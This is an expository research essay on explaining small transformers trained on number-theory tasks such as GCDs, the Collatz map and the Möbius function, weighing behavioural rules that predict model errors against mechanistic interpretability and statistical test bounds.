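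Collatz inputs in base 27 have at most nine digits, and the modulus is only 16, so the required sum is smaller than any in the modular addition experiments. But 90% of Collatz inputs are above $10^{11}$, so the models almost never receive short sums to start from. Charton and Narayanan changed only the distribution of k, which leaves most inputs long. Drawing n log-uniformly would provide short ones.

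The sum is simpler if B is one more than a multiple of $2^p$, because all the weights are then 1 and a model can just add the digits, as in the test for 29 in base 30. For example, the digits of 213 in base 9 are 2, 5 and 6. They add up to 13, and both 13 and 213 leave remainder 5 on division by 8.

Bases 9, 17 and 33 are each one more than a power of two (8, 16 and 32), and they do unusually well. In one of the two published runs they are the three best odd bases, all above 82%, with the next at 71.8%. In the other run they are among the best five. The table compares the number of binary digits that a plain digit sum provides with the number that each model seems to use, judging by its accuracy:

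| Base | Largest power of 2 dividing B − 1 | Digits from the plain sum | Digits used, main run | Digits used, other run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 32 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 17 | 16 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 49 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 25 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 45 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 15 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 27 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In both runs, every odd-base model uses at least as many binary digits as the plain sum provides. This pattern is suggestive, but it emerged from looking at the results afterwards, and it leaves a lot unexplained. Most models use more digits than the sum provides. The base-9 model uses five although the sum gives only three, so it must have some way to handle unequal weights. Base 45 does as well as base 9 in the main run, even though its sum is much less convenient. Base 49 does worse than base 17 despite having the same advantage.

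Base 15 might have a different shortcut, because its digit weights alternate between 1 and −1 modulo 16. But the digit weights in base 31 alternate the same way modulo 32, and the base-31 model reached only 71% in one run and 68% in the other.

GCD models in large odd bases are another comparison, since they too must learn divisibility by powers of two. In base 2025, Charton's model learned the divisors 2, 4 and 8 at epochs 217, 493 and 832, one binary digit at a time. Because 2025 − 1 is a multiple of 8, adding a number's digits is enough to test whether it is divisible by 2, 4 or 8, and operands below a million have at most two digits. In base 2209, the same test works for powers of two up to 32, but the model learned 2 and never learned 4.

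### What a new model can show about an old one

Odd-base models fail when trained to predict k and k', but other models in the same bases calculate κ(n) correctly for several pairs of loop lengths, which requires distinguishing inputs with different loop lengths. A new model's failure to learn part of a task therefore doesn't show that a model trained on the whole task lacks that ability. The new model starts from different weights and receives different feedback, so it may never find a solution that training on the whole task would have produced.

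The base-32 model trained on loop lengths gets them all right, but the one trained on the full step fails on every input with k above 9. The first result therefore shows that a network of this kind can learn to read the endings, but not that the full-step model has done so.

Probing the encoder of the original base-27 Collatz model for n modulo 16 would be more informative. A later version of Gomezjurado Gonzalez's study shows why such a test needs baselines. In base 8, probes recovered n modulo 16 perfectly from a trained encoder, an encoder with random weights, and the raw input digits. The early success of probes in that base is therefore not evidence of learning.

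Replacing the probe with a full decoder would bring another problem, because a decoder given enough data can learn the missing part of the calculation by itself. Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained new decoders on the outputs of a trained encoder and a random one. With 1,000 training integers, the decoders reached 96% accuracy with the trained encoder and 27% with the random one. With 50,000, they exceeded 98% with either encoder and were slightly more accurate with the random one.

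Even if a probe found the binary ending in the base-27 model, the model might not use it. Darade and Thorat could recover the quotient $N/B^D$ from activations at the token for D, the requested digit position. They then replaced the values the output positions received from that token with values from another example. The answer changed when the examples differed in D but not when they differed only in N or B, although the quotient depends on all three. A similar replacement in a Collatz model, between inputs with different binary endings, could test whether the ending determines which formula the model applies.

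## The same approach applied to other arithmetic functions

Charton used this approach on matrices before applying it to GCDs. *What is my math transformer doing?* studies a transformer trained to diagonalise symmetric 5 × 5 matrices, which means finding five numbers (eigenvalues) and five perpendicular directions (eigenvectors) that together describe the matrix. The model solved 92% of test cases, but its eigenvalues were within 1% of the correct ones in 99.9% of all cases. Almost all the failures came from eigenvectors that were not quite perpendicular. The condition number, a standard measure of this defect, is 1 when the eigenvectors are perfectly perpendicular, and predicting success whenever it was below 1.045 was right in 99.3% of cases. For matrix inversion, a related task, the condition number of the input matrix was enough to predict success or failure in 98% of cases without running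 the model. With these rules one can predict when a model will fail, whereas for GCDs one can also predict its exact wrong answer.

### Recognising squarefree numbers

An integer is squarefree if no square greater than 1 divides it. For example, 30 is squarefree, but 12 is not, because 4 divides it. The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if n is not squarefree, so μ(12) = 0. Otherwise it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, so μ(6) = 1 and μ(30) = −1. No known method of computing μ(n) is much faster than factoring n.

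A network trained to predict whether n is squarefree from n itself learns to recognise multiples of 4, then of 9, then of 25. These three tests classify about 97% of integers correctly. Ellenberg, in *Machine Learning and Pure Mathematics*, describes the outcome as accuracy near 100% with 0% of the concept learned.

*Studying Number Theory with Deep Learning* (Lowry-Duda, 2025) therefore uses an encoding that hides divisibility by squares. The models receive only the remainders when n is divided by each of the first 100 primes, from 2 to 541. For n = 25, these begin 1, 1, 0, 4, 3. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the first 13 remainders determine any n up to $10^{13}$, the largest in the experiment, but no single remainder shows whether 4 divides n. The study used Charton's software. *Mathematics and machine learning program* (Douglas, 2025) lists it among the results of a 2024 Harvard programme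 that Charton co-organised.

The models had four layers and about 10 million parameters, and were trained on 1.8 million integers. Within two epochs (here, 100,000 examples each), they correctly classified 70.64% of test integers as squarefree or not. Always answering "squarefree" would be right 60.79% of the time, because a random integer is squarefree with probability $6/\pi^2$. Two random integers have GCD 1 with the same probability, because a prime $p$ divides both of them as often as $p^2$ divides a single random integer.

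### Five failed experiments and a successful one

The obvious hypothesis was that the models partly reconstruct n from its remainders. Lowry-Duda trained new models on five other tasks to test it:

| Remainders given | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 primes | Output n | Complete failure |
| First 100 primes | Decide whether n is in the lower half of the range | No better than chance |
| First 100 primes | Output n mod 4 | Poor |
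| First 100 primes except 3 | Output n mod 3 | No better than chance |
| Second 100 primes (547 to 1223) | Decide whether n is squarefree | No better than chance |

The last failure was the most useful because the remainders modulo the second hundred primes also determine n, so a model that reconstructed n should have been able to use them. Since it could not, Lowry-Duda trained a model on n mod 2 and n mod 3 alone to find out which primes mattered. It reached 70.1% accuracy, almost as much as with all 100 remainders.

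A later test gave a similar result without retraining. Lowry-Duda (2026), in *Using ML to guide and inspire rigorous computational number theory*, describes scrambling a trained model's inputs. This had practically no effect on accuracy as long as the remainders modulo 2, 3 and 5 stayed intact.

### Why parity is nearly enough

Lowry-Duda derives the explanation from generating functions, but there is a more elementary argument. Every even squarefree number is twice an odd squarefree number, so up to any large limit there are half as many even ones as odd ones. Odd squarefree numbers therefore make up two thirds of all squarefree numbers. Since half of all integers are odd,

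$$P(\text{squarefree} \mid \text{odd}) = \frac{\frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{6}{\pi^2}}{\frac{1}{2}} \approx 0.81, \qquad P(\text{squarefree} \mid \text{even}) = \frac{\frac{1}{3} \cdot \frac{6}{\pi^2}}{\frac{1}{2}} \approx 0.41.$$

The best guess from parity alone is "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones. It is right for 81.05% of odd numbers and 59.47% of even ones, or 70.26% overall.

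Adding n mod 3 changes the probabilities but none of the guesses:

| n mod 6 | Share of integers | Probability of being squarefree | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5 | 1/3 | 91.2% | squarefree |
| 3 | 1/6 | 60.8% | squarefree |
| 2 or 4 | 1/3 | 45.6% | not squarefree |
| 0 | 1/6 | 30.4% | not squarefree |

For any set of primes, the probability that n is squarefree, given which of them divide it, is

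$$\frac{6}{\pi^2} \prod_{p \mid n} \frac{p}{p+1} \prod_{q \nmid n} \frac{q^2}{q^2-1}.$$

(The paper prints 1/(p + 1) in place of p/(p + 1). For even numbers this would give 0.20, which contradicts the paper's own value of 0.41.)

Checking divisibility by more primes helps very little. An even number n = 2m can be squarefree only if m is odd, so the probability that n is squarefree is at most one half, whichever odd primes divide it, and the guess for even numbers never changes. For odd numbers, the guess first changes when 3, 5 and 7 all divide n, because the probability that n is squarefree then falls to 44%. According to Lowry-Duda, using divisibility by the first 25 primes raises the score only to 70.34%.

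The formula also explains why the second hundred primes didn't help. Learning that 547 divides n lowers the probability that n is squarefree only from 60.8% to 60.7%, so the constant guess is still the best prediction for a model that can't reconstruct n.

### Similar scores, different answers

The published counts of right and wrong answers cover 20,000 test integers (the text gives the size of the test set as 200,000). With 20,000, the sampling error is about 0.3 percentage points, so the gap between 70.64% and 70.34% could easily be chance. But the counts also show that the model does not simply follow parity:

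| | Model | Parity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Squarefree numbers classified correctly | 77.9% | 66.7% |
| Other numbers classified correctly | 59.4% | 75.8% |
| All numbers classified correctly | 70.6% | 70.3% |

The model classified 63% of the integers as squarefree and the parity rule classifies 50%, so the two must disagree on at least 13% of them.

The likely reason is that some guesses hardly affect accuracy. About 14% of integers are even and have no odd prime factor below 50. Such a number is squarefree with probability 49.8%, so a model that labeled all of them squarefree would lose only about 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. Nobody has checked whether these are the numbers on which the model departs from the rule. Lowry-Duda's explanation accounts well for the model's accuracy but does not predict individual answers as the GCD rules do.

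### The sign of the Möbius function

Models trained to predict μ(n) itself reached 50.98% accuracy, compared with 39.2% for always answering 0. Their success again came only from recognising numbers that are not squarefree. When Lowry-Duda trained and tested models only on squarefree numbers, where μ(n) is either 1 or −1, accuracy was close to 50%, about what random guessing would achieve.

Lowry-Duda's parity strategy for this task answers 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, which is right half the time. Here the remainder modulo 3 does help, because an odd multiple of 3 has μ(n) = 0 with probability 39%, and 1 or −1 with probability 30% each, so 0 is the better answer. This change raises the strategy's accuracy to 51.5%, slightly above the trained model's.

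Lowry-Duda ends the paper with a challenge to train a model that distinguishes μ(n) = 1 from μ(n) = −1 with more than 51% accuracy, using only inputs that a computer can calculate quickly from n.

### Predicting and computing

Lowry-Duda attributes much of the initial difficulty to confusing two goals, computing μ(n) and predicting it. Mathematicians who discussed the results kept suggesting algorithms that compute μ(n) correctly for every n. But training rewards a model for predicting μ(n), and any correlation between input and answer helps with that. For example, parity is a good predictor of whether a number is squarefree, though it isn't enough to compute the answer.

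The GCD models are closer to computing. When the true GCD is on a base-10 model's list of learned divisors, the model is right almost every time. But its answer of 1 for a pair with GCD 7 is a statistical guess. Lowry-Duda compares the two kinds of model and suggests that giving a model many remainders is like writing n in several bases at once. Each prime used as a modulus then has a one-symbol divisibility test, as 2 and 5 do in base 10.

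Lowry-Duda proposes using small transformers as "one-sided oracles". If a model predicts a function better than chance, its inputs must contain information about that function, although the prediction doesn't explain why. Failure is much harder to interpret, because the data, the model or the information in the inputs may be insufficient. In the failed experiment on n mod 4, for example, the 100 remainders determine n, and therefore n mod 4, but the models still could not predict it.

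The encoding can also cause such a failure. Huang (2026), in *From Explicit Algorithm Extraction to Sparse Search*, gives the example of finding 9293 from its remainders 1 and 23 on division by 101 and 103. The task is hard for a transformer that represents both remainders with the same set of learned vectors, because a remainder of 1 means something different for each modulus. It becomes much easier when each modulus has its own set. So the models in Lowry-Duda's experiments may have failed to reconstruct n partly because of how they represented the remainders.

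### Theorems on learning the Möbius function

Two papers from April 2026 prove that the Möbius function is hard to learn, in different senses. Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function*, considers models that receive either remainders modulo many primes or the digits of n in a fixed prime base. The theorems cover three kinds of learning method:

| Method | How it learns | What it would need to learn μ(n) |
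|---|---|---|
| Kernel methods, such as ridge regression and support vector machines | Fits a weighted sum of fixed features | Too many examples and too many features |
| Noisy gradient descent | Repeatedly adjusts parameters, with random noise added to each step | Too many steps or too much precision |
| Correlational statistical queries | Asks for the approximate average of μ(n) times a chosen function | Too many queries or too much precision |

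"Too many" means more than any fixed power of the number of remainders or digits. Learning means achieving a slightly lower squared error than always answering 0. Recognising squarefree numbers does not reduce this error unless the model also has some information about the sign, so the theorems are consistent with Lowry-Duda's 70.64%.

All three theorems represent each remainder or digit as a point on a circle and assume that the learning method works equally well when those circles are rotated. Fully connected networks of any depth and width meet this condition if their initial weights are Gaussian. Pozdnyakov points out that the theorems do not always cover transformers with learned token vectors trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The theorems also apply only to sufficiently large inputs and do not specify how large they must be for a particular network. They therefore do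 not prove that Lowry-Duda's challenge is impossible, although Pozdnyakov expects that no method will learn the function in a meaningful sense.

Burstein, Iosevich and Sant (2026), in *Arithmetic Functions and Learning Theory*, place no restriction on the type of model but require much more of it. The learner must succeed on every function in a large class that contains the Möbius function, whatever the distribution of examples. For integers up to R, the learner then needs a number of examples proportional to R. Burstein and colleagues stress that this result applies to the whole class, not to the Möbius function alone. The class contains functions that are essentially random, whereas a program with the Möbius function built in would need no examples.

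### Looking inside a modular exponentiation model

Africa and colleagues studied modular exponentiation (the remainder when $a^b$ is divided by c) by analysing the model's behaviour and inspecting its internals. Accuracy jumped simultaneously for values of c that are multiples of 23. The model also made a regular mistake early in training, answering 19 for all 10,012 test examples whose correct answer was 91.

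That pattern did not hold in a better test. The 10,012 examples contained only 512 distinct ones, because the sampling method favoured small numbers. When Africa and colleagues removed duplicates and tested many more inputs, 1 became the most common answer, and 19 remained only for inputs that were common in training. They suggest that 1 is a fallback for rare inputs.

Examining the model's token vectors did not explain either finding. Africa and colleagues plotted the vectors before and after the jump for the multiples of 23, and coloured them by properties such as parity, smallest prime factor and remainder modulo 5. The vectors moved closer together after the jump but did not clearly group by any of these properties, even for multiples of 23.

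Interventions gave a more definite result, though on a simpler task. Africa and colleagues used 100 problems where $a^b$ is smaller than c, so the answer is $a^b$, and replaced the activations of individual attention heads with values from other problems. They conclude that the heads in the decoder's last layer are sufficient for ordinary exponentiation. However, the paper describes the final test as replacing the activations of the selected heads, and a test of sufficiency should replace those of all the other heads instead. It is therefore less certain than they suggest that the calculation happens in the selected heads. The result also doesn't show how the model finds remainders.

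### An algorithm from a model that makes no mistakes

Inspecting the model's internals was much more productive for a problem about Dyck paths. *From Black Box to Bijection* (Huang, Jackson and Lee, 2025) studies these paths, which are sequences of equally many up-steps (1) and right-steps (0) in which, counting from the start, the 0s never outnumber the 1s. The zeta map turns each Dyck path into a Dyck path of the same length, and no two paths give the same result. Mathematicians already had several algorithms for computing it.

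Huang and colleagues trained a transformer with one encoder layer, one decoder layer and a single attention head to compute the zeta map on paths of 26 steps, and it reached 100% accuracy. The behavioural approach can reveal little about how this model works, because there are no wrong answers to explain and every correct algorithm for the zeta map produces the same outputs.

The clues came from the model's attention. The level of a position is the number of 1s up to that point minus the number of 0s. When the decoder produced its first output, it attended to the positions with the highest levels. It gave little attention to up-steps and then shifted its attention along neighbouring right-steps. Removing all attention to up-steps lowered accuracy by only 1.5%, which supports the idea that the decoder doesn't need them.

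From these patterns, Huang and colleagues constructed a new algorithm, the scaffolding map. It starts at the highest peaks, where an up-step meets a right-step, and works down both sides of each peak one level at a time. At every level it reads the positions it has reached from right to left, including any new peaks. For example, the path 110010 has peaks at positions 2 and 5, with levels 2 and 1:

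| Level | Positions read | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 0 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

The result is 110100. Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026) prove in a longer paper, *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability*, that the algorithm gives the zeta map for paths of every length, apart from a difference in convention that reverses the output path and swaps its 0s and 1s.

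The proof about the algorithm does not depend on the network, and it is less certain that the network follows the same steps. Probes recovered the levels from its encoder with 84% accuracy, and Huang and colleagues say the model runs only a "fuzzy" version of the scaffolding map. They also found that small models with different random starting weights can solve the task in different ways.

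## What input-output evidence can and cannot establish

Huang and colleagues proved that the scaffolding map is a correct algorithm, but not that their network runs it. The GCD and Collatz rules leave a similar gap. They predict what a model outputs, and it takes more evidence to show how the model arrives at that output. The table separates five claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one above it:

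| Claim | GCD models | Collatz models |
|---|---|---|
| A rule matches the model's outputs on the test distribution | Yes, unless the training data are balanced | Yes, apart from the errors in the best bases |
| The rule predicts the model's errors from its correct answers | Yes, exactly | Yes, exactly for power-of-two errors in odd bases and approximately for most others |
| The rule holds throughout training | Mostly, with short exceptions while a model learns a divisor | Probably, but the published error analysis covers only trained models |
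| The model runs a particular algorithm | Not established, though some algorithms are very unlikely | Not established, and one step is unknown in odd bases |
| Particular activations encode particular quantities, and the model uses them | No evidence | No evidence |

Matching the outputs achieves little by itself, because a list of a GCD model's 100 answers would match them too. R3 does much better, since it derives 87 wrong answers in base 10 from 13 right ones.

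Less data supports the claim about training. Charton reports that R1 to R3 hold at all times during training, but publishes detailed predictions only for selected epochs. For the Collatz task, the 56 models partly compensate for the missing data because they stopped at different accuracy levels and so serve as snapshots of different stages.

### What the rules predict in advance

We can use the GCD rules to make some predictions before training. For example, Charton's main experiments do not include base 14. Since 14 is 2 × 7, a model trained in that base should output 7 for GCD 21 and 1 for GCD 15. Once it has learned enough powers of 2 and 7, it should get about 82.7% of random pairs right. Publishing these predictions before training the model would be a demanding test of the rules that takes little compute.

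An experimenter still has to infer the learned prime powers from the model's correct answers, but this leaves little freedom to fit the predictions to the results. For GCDs up to 100 in base 10, the highest learned exponent can be from 0 to 6 for the prime 2 and from 0 to 2 for the prime 5, so only 21 different sets of 100 answers are compatible with R1 to R3. The number rises to 105 in base 30. This freedom grows once a model learns primes that do not divide the base.

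For a Collatz model, the experimenter has to measure $k_{\max}$ and the largest correct k' for each k. A base-27 model requires five such measurements, but all five follow from the number of final binary digits the model seems to use. The theory does not predict this number, which can differ even between models that use the same base.

### How much a random test can rule out

Suppose that a rule fails on an unknown share p of all inputs. The probability that N random tests contain no failure is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this probability to 5% gives the largest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

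$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If 100,000 random tests produce no exception, the exception rate is at most about 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. This still allows up to about 30 million exceptions among the $10^{12}$ GCD pairs, or 15 million among the $5 \cdot 10^{11}$ Collatz inputs.

The real evidence is weaker than this best case. R1 covers only 99.9% of pairs, and the remaining 0.1% would be a billion pairs. The stratified test set contains about 1,000 pairs for each GCD, so even a perfect result for one GCD is compatible with an exception rate of up to 0.3%. For GCD 97, that would be nearly 200,000 exceptions among about 65 million pairs.

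More tests lower the bound in proportion. Ten million tests without an exception would leave at most about 300,000 exceptional pairs. But more random tests reveal little about inputs that random sampling almost never produces. Charton tested all GCD models on uniformly drawn operands, and both operands are below 1,000 in only one pair in a million. Nine out of ten natural test sets contain no such pair. Similarly, only about three in 100,000 random odd numbers have k of 16 or more, so the Collatz rule is almost untested on very long first loops.

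In models trained on log-uniform operands, any exceptions are likely to involve small numbers, because the same small pairs recur often in training. The pair (29, 58), for example, appears about 900 times in 1,000 epochs. The base-10 model hasn't learned 29 as a divisor, so G3 predicts that it will answer 1 for this pair. But it could easily have memorised the correct answer, 29, and the usual tests would not reveal this.

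Here an experimenter can choose the inputs. About a million pairs have both operands below 1,000, as many as in ten ordinary test sets, so one could test them all without needing a statistical bound.

### Three procedures with the same answers

Even a perfect match on all $10^{12}$ pairs would not identify the algorithm. Base 2 is the simplest example. For the operands 24 and 36, which are 11000 and 100100 in binary, at least three procedures give the base-2 model's answer:

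| Procedure | Steps for 24 and 36 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Count the zeros at the end of each operand and use the smaller count | 24 has three and 36 has two | 2² = 4 |
| Run Euclid's algorithm and discard the odd part of the result | The GCD is 12, which is 4 × 3 | 4 |
| Try 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 until one divides both | 8 does not divide 36, but 4 divides both | 4 |

The procedures agree on every pair whose GCD is at most 100, so no test on such pairs can separate them.

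Euclid's algorithm is still a poor candidate. A network that had computed a GCD of 12 could lower its loss by outputting it, so training is unlikely to preserve a step that discards the factor of 3. The algorithm also takes about a dozen successive divisions for typical numbers up to a million, yet one-layer networks in base 30 do almost as well as those with 24 layers. Finally, base-10 models trained on balanced GCDs gave the same answer for GCDs 3 and 7, although telling them apart would have lowered their loss considerably. These arguments use what we know about the models' training and architecture, as well as comparisons of their outputs with the correct answers.

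Charton's published predictions do not help to decide whether a model counts zeros or tests a list of divisors. Testing a list is closer to the sieve that Charton proposes. Pairs with a larger common power of 2 might help to distinguish the two methods. If both operands are multiples of 128, a model that counts zeros without limit would output at least 128, while a model whose list ends at 64 would output 64. About six in 100,000 random pairs meet this condition, but the published predictions stop at GCD 100. An output of 64 would be less informative than an output of 128 or more, since a model could also count zeros only up to six.

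Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, studied transformers whose algorithms were known in advance. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures by hand as transformers, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so a network's accuracy is almost no evidence of which procedure it uses.

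The networks' internal activations did reveal differences in procedure. Sun and Toneva's method alters parts of a network that don't affect its behaviour, then checks whether the original resembles the altered copy more than it resembles another network. A score near 1 means the comparison cannot tell the two networks apart. Networks with the same procedure scored high, while the average score was 0.43 among the four sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method does not describe either procedure, but it could compare a trained base-2 model with a hand-built network that counts zeros.

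### Further evidence from outside the network

The order in which a model learns can help narrow down which algorithm it uses, even without access to its activations. Examples are the batches in which GCD models learn divisors and the order in which Collatz models learn loop lengths. It is less clear how much this order varies between runs, because Charton usually reports only the best of three or six GCD models for each base.

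Changing the training data can also help explain a model's predictions. Training on balanced GCDs provided the best evidence that GCD models sort pairs into classes. The wrong answers of the odd-base Collatz models that failed on changed data might be just as informative, but nobody has published an analysis of them.

Evidence from inputs outside the training range is almost entirely missing. If a base-10 GCD model were given eight-digit operands and its answers still followed R3, that would suggest it uses only the final digits. Failure would be ambiguous, because the model has never received a digit in that position and might fail whatever algorithm it uses.

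Researchers could also test Collatz models on even numbers. Charton and Narayanan mention a possible definition of κ for even inputs, but they trained and tested only on odd ones. The last binary digit of an odd number is always 1, so a model trained only on odd numbers doesn't need to check it. The model's answers to even inputs would show which odd inputs it treats the same way, and perhaps how it finds the other binary digits.

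Some tests reveal less about how a model works than they appear to. For example, one could change all but the last four digits of each operand in a base-10 pair and check that the answer stays the same. R3 already implies that it will, because divisibility by any of the divisors the model has learned depends on at most the last four digits. A positive result would confirm that the other digits do not affect the output, but the network could still process them and then cancel their effect.

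The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers would be more useful than its answers alone. A base-10 model that cannot detect multiples of 3 should give the answer 3 a probability of about 9% for every pair whose GCD has no factor of 2 or 5. If this probability were higher for pairs with GCD 3 than for pairs with GCD 7, the model would have some information about divisibility by 3 that its answers do not show. Tracking the probabilities in base 1000 could show whether the model made hidden progress during the 100 epochs when its loss was flat. Charton's published tables give only the answers and how often each occurs.

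### How complete the Collatz account is

The abstract of the Collatz paper calls its findings "a full account of the algorithms learned by the models", but its discussion section says that how odd-base models learn the binary form of their input "remains a mystery". Both statements can be correct only if "algorithm" has a narrow meaning. Charton and Narayanan show which formula a model applies to each binary ending. In base 27, however, the input does not contain the binary ending, so any algorithm for the task needs a step that finds it.

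The account also does not explain the wrong digits in bases 24 and 32, so it is incomplete for both the odd bases and the best even ones.

The paper includes two algorithms for κ(n). One works out the length of each loop before running it, and the other checks after every step whether the current number is odd or even. They give the same result for every input.

The models' errors provide some evidence about the algorithm. Suppose a model ran either algorithm but had to stop the first loop after $k_{\max}$ up-steps, which is 3 in base 19. Starting from 63, three up-steps give 95, 143 and then 215. Since 215 is odd, the second loop would not start and the model would answer 215. Under Charton and Narayanan's rule, however, the model halves once more and answers about 107.5. This one-halving pattern covers 90% of the base-19 model's hard errors.

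The models seem to choose from a list of complete formulas, using the most common remaining one when they cannot identify the right one. This fits their errors much better than a shortened version of either algorithm does. Correct answers alone could not support this conclusion, because both algorithms also produce them. The errors do not show how the model calculates each formula. For example, it could multiply by 9 and divide by 8 in one operation, or work through the steps separately.

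In *Mathematical Discovery*, Charton says that the Collatz work could explain the algorithm, but also asks whether researchers can probe the information in the model's internal representations. The rules explain much of the algorithm but do almost nothing to answer that question.

### Advantages of staying outside the network

The behavioural approach takes little compute. According to Charton and Narayanan, every experiment in the Collatz paper runs in a few hours on one machine with an outdated graphics processor. Testing a finished model takes even less, because it requires only running the model and comparing its answers with those a rule predicts.

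The predictions are also easy to score. In base 10, a program can check whether the model outputs 5 for a pair with GCD 15, and it can generate unlimited new pairs to test. Evaluating an explanation of a network's internals involves more choices. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) studied circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce a certain behaviour by themselves. A circuit consists of selected components and selected connections between them. Keeping all of those components' outgoing connections, instead of only the selected ones, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

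A behavioural rule does not depend on any theory of a network's parts, so one could test R3 on an LSTM in the same way as on a transformer. Researchers who study the internals first have to decide what the parts are, and the obvious candidates often work poorly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that individual neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things.

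Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. The GCD rules predict much of the network's behaviour without any established knowledge of its mechanisms. This may be enough for someone who only needs to know when a base-10 model will be wrong and what it will answer. The rules also help in studying the internals, because any correct explanation of the network has to account for its answer of 5 when the GCD is 15.

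Although the experiments take little compute, no one appears to have published an independent replication of the GCD or Collatz results, or a study of the internals of these particular models. The closest work is by Charton and Kempe, who trained further GCD models, and by Gomezjurado Gonzalez, who examined models of a single Collatz step. Charton has released code for both tasks. A replication with several runs per base and every prediction made public would resolve several inconsistencies in the published tables.

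### What internal inspection adds

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, requires a mechanistic explanation to identify where in the network a calculation happens, describe how the parts combine, predict behaviour on new examples and be testable by interventions. The GCD rules meet only the prediction requirement.

Changing a network's activations could distinguish between procedures that give the same answers. The operands 10 and 16 are 1010 and 10000 in binary. The smaller number of final zeros is one, so the base-2 model answers 2. If the network counts zeros, some of its activations should encode the count for each operand. An experimenter could replace those for the first operand with activations from a pair whose first operand is 24, which ends in three zeros in binary. The smaller count would then be three, and the answer should change to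 8, although the input is still 10 and 16. A network that ran Euclid's algorithm would have no such counts to replace before it had found the GCD.

This test requires finding the right activations first, and failing to find them would not prove that they don't exist. But unlike any number of ordinary input-output tests, an intervention that worked for many pairs would be direct evidence for both the counting algorithm and the quantities it uses.

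Barez and colleagues list verifying that a model lacks a capability among the tasks that call for internal analysis. Outputs alone are not enough for this. For example, the base-10 GCD model answers 1 for pairs with GCD 7, but it might still have partial information about divisibility by 7. That information would not affect the model's current answers, but it could matter if someone trained the model further.

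### Internal explanations are not unique either

One reply is that inspecting a network does not guarantee a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1.

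One tiny network contains 85 circuits that reproduce XOR perfectly. The neurons in each circuit can be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways that fit the activations. This gives 45,543 explanations of the network, most of them incompatible with one another.

Interventions did not narrow the explanations to one. Méloux and colleagues also took two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network where each might run. They accepted a match only if changing the network's activations always had the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. Both algorithms passed, with a total of 159 matches. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number but did not make the explanation unique.

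Makou and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by outputting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers extracted 75 circuits using tokens of different frequencies. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare tokens also worked for common tokens, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

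Makou and colleagues conclude that different circuits can carry out the same computation, so finding one circuit does not identify the mechanism. When they trained small transformers on a task that requires two different rules, the same tests did detect a difference. In this case, the circuits differ more in which connections researchers select than in what the model computes.

One response is to look for what different networks have in common. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three small transformers to predict a random process with four states. Their weights were almost unrelated, but in each network a three-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional activations, called the core, was enough for the task, and removing it reduced accuracy to chance. The three cores were nearly perpendicular to each other but contained almost the same information.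 Networks trained on modular addition also had similar cores, although they used different sets of rotations to get the same answers. Applying the method to base-2 GCD models from several runs could show whether they share something like a count of zeros.

Internal evidence is still useful when it does not identify a unique explanation. Any explanation that fits both the outputs and the interventions also fits the outputs alone, so testing interventions as well can rule out candidates but cannot add any. Méloux and colleagues count so many explanations partly because each must specify where in the network a step happens. R3 avoids this problem because it makes no claim about location, but it therefore leaves open where the steps happen.

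Whether uniqueness matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour or helps to control it. The GCD rules are already a good explanation for prediction, but they would be a poor guide to which weights to change if someone wanted the base-10 model to learn 3.

### Whether the approach transfers to language models

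Charton and Narayanan expect their approach to be useful for a broad range of problems. A natural next step is to apply it to arithmetic errors in language models. Bie and colleagues' two main types of addition error cover most of the mistakes made by two commercial models. These types describe how an answer is wrong but, unlike R3, do not predict the exact answer to every new problem.

Outside arithmetic, an experimenter could still look for patterns in the errors, but would have no equivalent of number theory from which to guess that one simple rule produces them all. A question can also be worded in many ways, and a language model may answer the same wording differently each time. R1 is useful because GCD models have neither problem.

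The statistical bound is also harder to apply. It requires a random sample of the inputs the model will receive. Such a sample is easy to draw for integers up to a million, but nobody can sample next year's prompts, and users may deliberately search for inputs that cause failures. Even with a perfect sample, a bound of 3 in 100,000 would allow up to 30,000 exceptions a day in a system that answers a billion prompts daily.

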